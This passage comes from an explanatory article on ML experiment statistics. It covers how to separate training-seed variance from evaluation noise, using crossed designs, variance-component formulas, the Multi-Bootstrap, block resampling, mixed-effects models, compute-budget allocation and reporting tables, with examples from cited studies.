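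The best of ten scores is typically 1.54 standard deviations better than average, which here is an apparent gain of 0.031. Training accounts for only 4% of the variance, so the expected real gain is 4% of 0.031, or 0.0012. Treating the whole apparent gain as real assumes that evaluation noise is negligible, and rescoring the same ten models with new evaluation seeds would show that it isn't.

*Memory or a Clock* (2026) builds this check into a comparison of two kinds of network that learn to act on small grid maps. It trains both with the same 30 seeds and separates real differences between seeds from differences between maps, from the tendency of some seeds to do well on particular maps, and from evaluation noise. It then calculates a noise share:

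noise share = (evaluation variance / number of maps) / variance of single-evaluation scores between seeds

In the example with ten models, the share would be 0.0004 / 0.000416, or 96%. With the original numbers it would be 4%, and one test per model would be enough to estimate the training variance.

A change of test set can also look like a training effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods that train language models on their own answers, compared the number of problems a model learned to solve with the number it stopped solving. It tested seed 0 on the full problem set but seeds 1 and 2 on a sample of 175 problems, so a difference between seed 0 and the other two could come from either the seed or the test set. The audit therefore used its existing results to rescore seed 0 on the same 175 problems.

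For a method that trains on majority-vote answers, the run with seed 0 still lost only 0.55 problems for each one it gained, while the runs with the other two seeds lost 1.53 and 1.33. The method looked helpful with one seed and harmful with two, and the choice of problems did not explain the difference. The correction needed no extra computing, but it was possible only because the team had kept the results for each problem.

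### Reporting "five seeds" without saying which

A table entry such as "0.450 ± 0.004 over five seeds" may describe very different experiments. The training and evaluation deviations of 0.02 and 0.004 would give these typical results:

| What the five seeds changed | Typical deviation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, with the same test draws | 0.020 | the procedure on this set of draws |
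| Training and test draws together | 0.0204 | the procedure, with some test noise |
| Test draws only | 0.004 | the precision of one model's score |
| Nothing that affects the forecast | 0 | nothing |

Someone who plans to retrain the model and reads 0.004 as training variance would underestimate the variation between models by a factor of five. Without the label, a reader can't correct the mistake from the table.

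*End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026), a paper on components of radio chips, includes a submission checklist that requires researchers to state which source of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The team answers that its error bars do not measure variation between training seeds. It also calculated them as if predictions at different frequencies were independent, even for the same chip layout.

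*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explicitly labels its error bars as standard deviations over three training seeds, not standard errors. The team scored all six models with one frozen copy of the evaluation code on identical test files. This helped them explain why one checkpoint scored 0.1386 in the new evaluation but 0.137 in an earlier one, which had used some different test files. The two evaluations agreed exactly on the files that were the same.

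### A registered audit of where randomness enters

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, order the sources of variation. They wrote down their main analyses and predictions before finishing the study, and logged 147 later amendments. Most of their experiments concern programs that extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents. They use the term "evaluation contract" for the choices that turn a model's outputs into a score, such as the scoring rule, the version of the answer key and the threshold for accepting a prediction.

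They predict that the standard deviation of a comparison across seeds grows with the level at which randomness enters:

scoring ≤ decoding ≤ training ≤ differences between differences

Decoding means turning a model's internal scores into predictions. A difference between differences might be the change in one model's score under a new threshold, minus the corresponding change for another model. The proof assumes that each level contains all the randomness of the level before it and adds independent randomness. Variances of independent amounts add, so the total variance can't fall from one level to the next.

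The data support the ordering only weakly. Across 15 measurements, the rank correlation between level and standard deviation was 0.66, but the measurements overlapped. After the strictest removal of overlaps, six measurements remained and the correlation was 0.36, below the criterion of 0.5 that Lu and colleagues had set. The ordering is a sensible default for planning, but it does not show how large the gaps between levels are.

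Those gaps varied widely in the audit. For most of the comparisons with several seeds, the half-width of the bootstrap interval was 1.2 to 1.8 times the between-seed deviation, so test sampling was at least as important as the seed. In one comparison, on a Chinese dataset called HacRED, the between-seed deviation was instead 5.1 times the half-width. When Lu and colleagues included the seeds in that interval, it no longer excluded zero with five seeds. They estimate that eight would be enough, although they had to assume equal variances for ten of the 15 seeds.

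A related result on HacRED shows how the bootstrap interval can mislead. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of the same threshold change on F1 in three training runs and got +0.031, +0.031 and −0.017. Resampling the documents gave an average effect of 0.015 with an interval from 0.003 to 0.027, which excludes zero. A t-interval based on the three runs extends from about −0.05 to 0.08. Lu and colleagues therefore call the result preliminary.

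The audit also shows how easy it is to confuse training seeds with decoding seeds. One passage describes the HacRED seeds as three training runs with ten added later, 13 in total, and another describes them as a grid of 15 decoding seeds. A reader can't be sure which kind of randomness the factor of 5.1 measures.

### What evaluation-seed checks are good for

Repeated testing of frozen models is still worth doing, most obviously because it takes little compute. If a researcher has saved the predictions, scoring them again doesn't require running the model. Lu and colleagues carried out 14 such audits, each with 10,000 bootstrap resamples, in 47 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Testing under new simulated faults takes longer because the model has to forecast again. These checks also measure the right quantity for a user who will deploy the checkpoint.

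Evaluation-only checks can also reveal a fragile ranking before any retraining. Lu and colleagues changed one scoring choice at a time in 57 comparisons of frozen models, and the order reversed in 13. Ten of those reversals came from the same choice, between a fixed threshold and one the system sets itself, so they are not independent evidence. If a lead disappears when the evaluator redraws the faults or switches to another legitimate answer key, a claim based on that lead needs a better test first.

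A fragile ranking of checkpoints does not show which training procedure is better. The audit compared two published methods, DREEAM and ATLOP, which were about tied under the original answer key, but ATLOP led by about two points under a corrected key. Lu and colleagues then trained both methods on corrected data with three seeds each, and DREEAM led by 0.66 points, trailed by 0.10 and led by 0.87.

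They report an average lead of 0.48 points with an interval from 0.07 to 0.88, and conclude that retraining preserves DREEAM's published advantage. But they calculated this interval by resampling documents, which leaves out the variation between training runs. A t-interval from the three differences runs from about −0.8 to 1.7. The retrained comparison therefore supports a claim about these six models but leaves open which method is better on average.

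Two checkpoints can also tie when one training procedure is better than the other. If the training deviation is again 0.02 and procedure A is better than B by 0.02 on average, one model from each will still land within 0.006 of the other about 13% of the time, which is too close for five evaluation seeds to separate. A researcher who dropped A because its first checkpoint tied would then discard the better procedure.

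## Experiments that measure both sources

To measure training noise and test noise separately, a researcher has to retrain the models and test every copy under several evaluation seeds. Windmann and colleagues instead redrew the test for a single set of trained models and, in a separate check, repeated training and search with three seeds. The table shows the largest change in worst-scenario degradation in each check.

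| Dataset | Largest shift after redrawing the test | Largest range over three training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.106 | 2.113 (PatchTST) |
| Penmanshiel wind turbine | 0.041 | 0.342 (TSMixer) |
| ETTh1 | 0.015 | 0.028 (GRU) |
| Road traffic | 0.062 | 0.118 (PatchTST) |

The columns are not quite comparable, because a shift is the distance from the original score and a range is the distance from the lowest score to the highest. On the air-quality data, the gap between the columns is too large for this difference to matter. PatchTST's degradation was 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347 under the three training seeds, while its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338.

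In effect, the two checks cover 7 of the 15 combinations of three trained copies and five test draws: one copy on all five draws, and all three copies on one draw. Running the other eight would take more testing but no more training, and would show whether the bad copy of PatchTST is equally bad under every test draw.

### The crossed design

A crossed design fills the whole table:

1. Train S models with each procedure, using a new training seed each time. Repeat the hyperparameter search for every seed if the claim covers tuning.
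2. Generate E test sets, each from its own evaluation seed, and save the corrupted inputs so that every model gets the same windows and faults.
3. Score every model on every test set. Each procedure now has a table with S rows and E columns.
4. Calculate the mean of each row, the mean of each column and the overall mean.
5. Calculate three mean squares:

M_T = E × Σ (row mean − overall mean)² / (S − 1)

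M_E = S × Σ (column mean − overall mean)² / (E − 1)

M_R = Σ (score − row mean − column mean + overall mean)² / ((S − 1) × (E − 1))

6. Convert them into variance components:

training seed: V_T = (M_T − M_R) / E

evaluation seed: V_E = (M_E − M_R) / S

remainder: V_R = M_R

The subtraction is necessary because each row mean averages only E noisy scores, so row means differ even when the training seed has no effect. These formulas give components of 72.3, 9.1 and 2.7 in the earlier example with three training seeds and four evaluation seeds.

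To compare procedures A and B, the researcher needs the standard error of the difference between their overall means:

(standard error)² = (a² + b²) / S + d² / E − (M_R of A + M_R of B) / (S × E)

a² and b² are the variances of each procedure's row means. For d², the researcher subtracts B's column mean from A's for each evaluation seed and takes the variance of the E differences. The last term removes remainder noise that the other two terms both include. With few training seeds, a 95% interval should use a multiplier from the t-distribution instead of 1.96. If training variance dominates, the multiplier is about 2.78 for three training seeds per procedure and 2.31 for five.

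The estimate V_T can be negative, even though a variance can't. If the training seed has no effect, a design with three models and four evaluation seeds gives a negative V_T 58% of the time. Negative estimates are also common when the effect is real but small. The researcher should report the negative estimate and use zero in its place when calculating a standard error. A negative estimate is not evidence that retraining makes no difference, especially with only three models. When averaging V_T over several datasets, the researcher should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros pushes the average up.

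### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues published a resampling method, the Multi-Bootstrap, along with their 25 retrained BERT models. The method gives an interval for the difference between two procedures without estimating variance components. It starts from a table of results for each procedure, with one row per test example and one column per seed.

1. Draw S seeds at random with replacement from the S available.
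2. Draw as many test examples as the test set contains, also with replacement.
3. Score every drawn seed on all the drawn examples, and average over the seeds.
4. Do the same for the other procedure with the same examples, and record the difference.
5. Repeat 1,000 times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded differences. The share of differences on the wrong side of zero is a p-value for the claim that one procedure is better.

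Step 4 reuses the drawn seeds if the new method modifies existing checkpoints, so each modified model stays paired with its original. If the two procedures trained their models separately, step 4 draws new seeds for the second procedure. When each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, Sellam and colleagues average over those versions within every resample.

They applied the method to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's preference for male or female pronouns and the real share of men and women in each one. Training each of the 25 models further on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average score from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). They then trained 25 new models on such text from the start. These scored 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models with the added training.

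| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the difference between 0.256 and 0.192 |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds shows a clear improvement on these 60 occupations, but the full analysis does not show that the improvement would hold for other occupations.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the same way of resampling for data such as film ratings, where each rating shares its viewer with some ratings and its film with others. Seeds and windows have the same structure. By the additive model described earlier, the true variance of the average error over S seeds and K windows is

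V_T / S + V_W / K + V_I / (S × K)

where V_W is the variance between windows and V_I the seed-by-window interaction, including any noise from separate fault draws. Owen's result for the bootstrap, in this notation, is approximately

V_T / S + V_W / K + (2V_T + 2V_W + 3V_I) / (S × K)

The estimated variance is only slightly too high when there are many seeds and many windows, unless the interaction between them is the main source of variance. If the interaction is the only source, the estimate is about three times too high, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), so the interval is about 1.7 times too wide. A comparison of well-trained networks could come close to this case, since Jordan's image classifiers differed mainly in which images they got wrong.

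Resampling individual cells of the table is much worse, because it estimates the contribution of the training seed as roughly V_T / (S × K) instead of V_T / S. With 10,000 windows, that estimate is about 10,000 times too small. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for data with this structure. An interval that is slightly too wide is usually better than one that is too narrow.

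### Resampling blocks of time

Sellam and colleagues assume independent test examples, but overlapping forecast windows are not independent. For forecasting, step 2 can instead draw blocks of consecutive windows, as the moving-block bootstrap does. The researcher sorts the errors by each window's starting hour and keeps every fault draw with its window. ETTh1 has 3,293 starting hours, or 19.6 one-week blocks, so each resample draws 20 blocks and cuts the last one short. Each resample uses the same blocks for both procedures so that hard weeks affect both.

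Adding blocks does not make up for having few seeds, and most studies have only three to five. Resampling three seeds with replacement gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws. One contains the lowest-scoring seed three times, and another contains the highest-scoring seed three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at either end, so if training variance dominates, the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest.

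That range misses the true average whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. For a symmetric distribution, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the "95%" interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. The table gives approximate figures for more seeds, assuming seed effects follow a bell curve.

| Training seeds | How often a nominal 95% interval contains the true average |
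|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 93% |

Seed effects can be far from normally distributed. For PatchTST on the air-quality data, the interval would run from 1.35 to 3.46, and the average of 2.06 is not close to the result for any of the three models. Windmann and colleagues traced the outlier to its settings. Under that training seed, 14 candidate configurations came within 3% of the best clean validation loss. Four of them combined a wide network with a high learning rate, and the search happened to select one of these. The four had a mean degradation of 2.39, with spikes as the worst fault, while the other ten averaged 1.33, with noise as the worst fault. Clean test error was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.340 and 0.336.

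Resampling can't reveal a failure that didn't occur with any of the seeds. If a procedure fails in one training run in ten, a set of five seeds will miss the failure 59% of the time, and intervals computed from those seeds won't reflect it. With three to five seeds, it is better to report every seed's score and use a t-interval for the average.

### Mixed-effects models and reliability

A crossed table often has gaps, perhaps because a run crashed or the compute ran out, and the mean-square formulas need a full one. Mixed-effects models can handle gaps. They combine fixed effects, for the things a researcher wants to compare, with random effects, for things that stand for a larger population, such as seeds and windows. A model for forecasters could be

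error = average + procedure + training run + window + noise

with the procedure fixed and the training run and window random. The software estimates all the variances together and usually keeps them at zero or above.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses such models for significance tests. Each test compares how probable the data are under two fitted models, one with a separate average for each system and one with a common average. If the common average makes the data much less probable, the systems differ. The researcher can also let the difference between systems depend on a property of the test data. For forecasters, this might be the season or the severity of the fault.

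Researchers reran a published method for fine-tuning a language model to summarise text. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary on a scale of 0 to 100. On news articles, the method's best run beat the baseline's best run by 44.72 to 44.15 on ROUGE-1. They then averaged all 30 versions of the method, which covered three strengths of a regularisation penalty, two noise types and five seeds. This average was 41.06, while the baseline stayed at 44.15. The best run's advantage came mostly from easy articles with common words, which made up less than a quarter of the data.

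To find the cause of the drop, they divided the variance in the new method's scores.

| Source | Share of variance, ROUGE-2 | Share of variance, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Which article it summarised | 62.7% | 47.9% |
| Strength of the penalty | 8.3% | 28.4% |
| Random seed | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Noise type | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Remainder | 28.3% | 23.4% |

The first row is also their reliability coefficient:

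φ = variance between test items / total variance

The paper cites a guideline that rates reliability below 50% as poor, 50% to 75% as moderate, 75% to 90% as good and above 90% as excellent. The method's reliability is therefore moderate on ROUGE-2 and poor on ROUGE-L, mainly because its scores depend on the penalty.

The coefficient φ describes a single score on a single article, and it can mislead about averages. The seed accounts for only 0.2% of the ROUGE-L variance, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible. But the seed's variance of 0.00004, on a scale of 0 to 1, is a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and averaging over more articles does not reduce it. The gap between the best runs on ROUGE-L was also 0.6 points. The estimate of the seed's variance is rough because it comes from five seeds. A high φ can also mean that some articles are much harder than others, which doesn't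 help to rank systems.

Their significance test cannot yet support a claim about training procedures because it has a random effect for each test item but none for each trained model. It therefore treats one model's errors on thousands of articles as independent evidence about the procedure, which is the pseudoreplication Hurlbert described. Adding a random effect for the training run, as in the forecasting model above, corrects this.

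### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has a budget of B GPU hours per procedure. Training one model costs c_T hours, including its search, and one evaluation costs c_E. If every evaluation of every model has its own independent draws, and V_E now stands for the whole variance between evaluations of one model, the variance of the procedure's average is

(V_T + V_E / E) / S

The budget fixes the number of models at S = B / (c_T + E × c_E). Substituting this gives

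variance = (V_T + V_E / E) × (c_T + E × c_E) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that do not depend on E, plus E × V_T × c_E and V_E × c_T / E. The sum of the last two is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of evaluations per model is

E = √( (c_T × V_E) / (c_E × V_T) )

The best number of evaluations per trained model, E, does not depend on the budget. A larger budget should go toward training more models, with the same number of evaluations for each.

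In this example, training a model takes 10 hours and each evaluation takes 0.25 hours, close to the ratio in the sensor-fault benchmark. The training deviation is 0.010 and the evaluation deviation is 0.006 (both invented). The formula gives √((10 × 36) / (0.25 × 100)) = 3.8, or about four evaluations per model. The table shows what could be run in 110 hours.

| Evaluations per model | Models trained | Standard error of the procedure's average |
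|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0033 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.0038 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.0045 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.0100 |

The first four rows differ little, so a rough estimate of the variances from a small pilot is enough. If a paper reported only evaluation noise, the last row would look like the most precise experiment, with a standard error of 0.006 / √400 = 0.0003. The real standard error is 33 times larger.

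Sharing the test draws changes the formula. When all the models of both procedures face the same E test sets, the part of the evaluation variance that affects everyone alike cancels from the comparison. The part that favours one procedure, V_P, remains, and training more models doesn't reduce it because they all face the same sets. Each procedure then contributes

V_T / S + V_P / E + V_R / (S × E)

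to the variance of the difference, and the best number of evaluations becomes

E = √( (c_T × V_R + B × V_P) / (c_E × V_T) )

If V_P is zero, this formula is the first one with V_E replaced by the smaller V_R. Otherwise, E grows with the budget. If the evaluation variance of 36 in the example splits into 25 that cancels, 4 for V_P and 7 for V_R, the best E is 4.5.

A researcher who only wants to compare the procedures can get a slightly smaller standard error by giving each pair of models, one from A and one from B, its own test sets. The shared part still cancels within each pair, and V_P is averaged over S × E sets instead of E. With ten models and four evaluations, the standard error of the difference is 0.0047 when all the models share the same sets and 0.0045 when each pair has its own. The gain is small because training variance dominates. However, this design doesn't separate the components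 as cleanly as the crossed design does.

By the same reasoning, the best number of training runs per hyperparameter search is the square root of (compute per search × training variance) / (compute per training run × search variance). Bouthillier and colleagues found that searches cause about as much variance as initial weights do. If the two variances are equal and a search trains 40 candidates, the best number is √40, or about six.

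### When retraining costs too much

A team that can train a large model only once can limit its claim to the frozen model. It can then spend its whole budget on test windows and faults, and the result is as solid as any other. Readers may apply the result to the training recipe, so the limit belongs in the same sentence as the result.

Researchers can also use models that someone else has retrained. The MultiBERTs release has 25 finished models and 140 checkpoints saved during the training of five of them. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each model size. A researcher can apply a new method to every model and bootstrap over the models. The conclusions then apply only to those architectures and training recipes, and the models may be older and smaller than the ones of interest.

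Retraining only the last stage of a model takes far less compute, but it can miss most of the variance. For the pronoun task, Sellam and colleagues kept each of their 25 BERT models fixed and trained five small networks on top of it. The 25 models' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, but it should have been only 0.05 if the pretraining seed had no effect. Pretraining also mattered more on unusual test data. On sentences built to defeat simple word-matching, two models gave the same answer 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% if they didn't.

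The last option is to borrow an estimate of V_T from a smaller model, another dataset or a published study, and add it to the evaluation noise:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × V_T + variance from testing)

If two models differ by 0.020, with a testing error of 0.002 and a borrowed training deviation of 0.010, the standard error of the difference is 0.014. The gap is then 1.4 standard errors, too small to show that one procedure is better.

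V_T can change greatly from one setting to the next. In the sensor-fault benchmark, with the same architecture and protocol, the standard deviation of PatchTST's degradation over three training seeds was 0.013 on ETTh1 and 1.21 on the air-quality data, more than 90 times as large.

A borrowed estimate should at least come with a sensitivity check. When Lu and colleagues filled in missing variances to work out how many seeds they needed, they varied an assumed parameter from 0 to 0.80 and got eight seeds every time. If the conclusion changes within a plausible range, it depends on the borrowed estimate.

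### What to report

For several of the experiments above, the table lists what the researcher redrew and what they held fixed, how many draws they made, and which claim the result supports.

| Experiment | Redrawn | Held fixed | Number of draws | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation check by Windmann and colleagues | test windows, faults | trained models, test period | 5 samples of 10,000 windows | how these trained models rank on this test period |
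| Training check by Windmann and colleagues | training and search seed | data, test period | 3 seeds | a rough idea of how much retraining changes the scores |
| Pronoun study by Sellam and colleagues, added training | pretraining seeds, occupations | recipe, training text | 25 seeds, 60 occupations | added training lowers bias on average for BERT models made this way |
| Summarisation study by Hagmann and colleagues, all settings | penalty, noise type, seed | training and test articles | 30 versions against 18 baseline seeds | how the method does on average over this grid of settings |
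| Crossed design from the budget example | training seeds, test windows, faults | training data, test period | 10 models per procedure, 4 test sets | which procedure has the lower average error on this test period |
| The same design with weekly blocks resampled | training seeds, weeks of the test period | training data | 10 models per procedure, 20 blocks | which procedure has the lower average error in similar periods |
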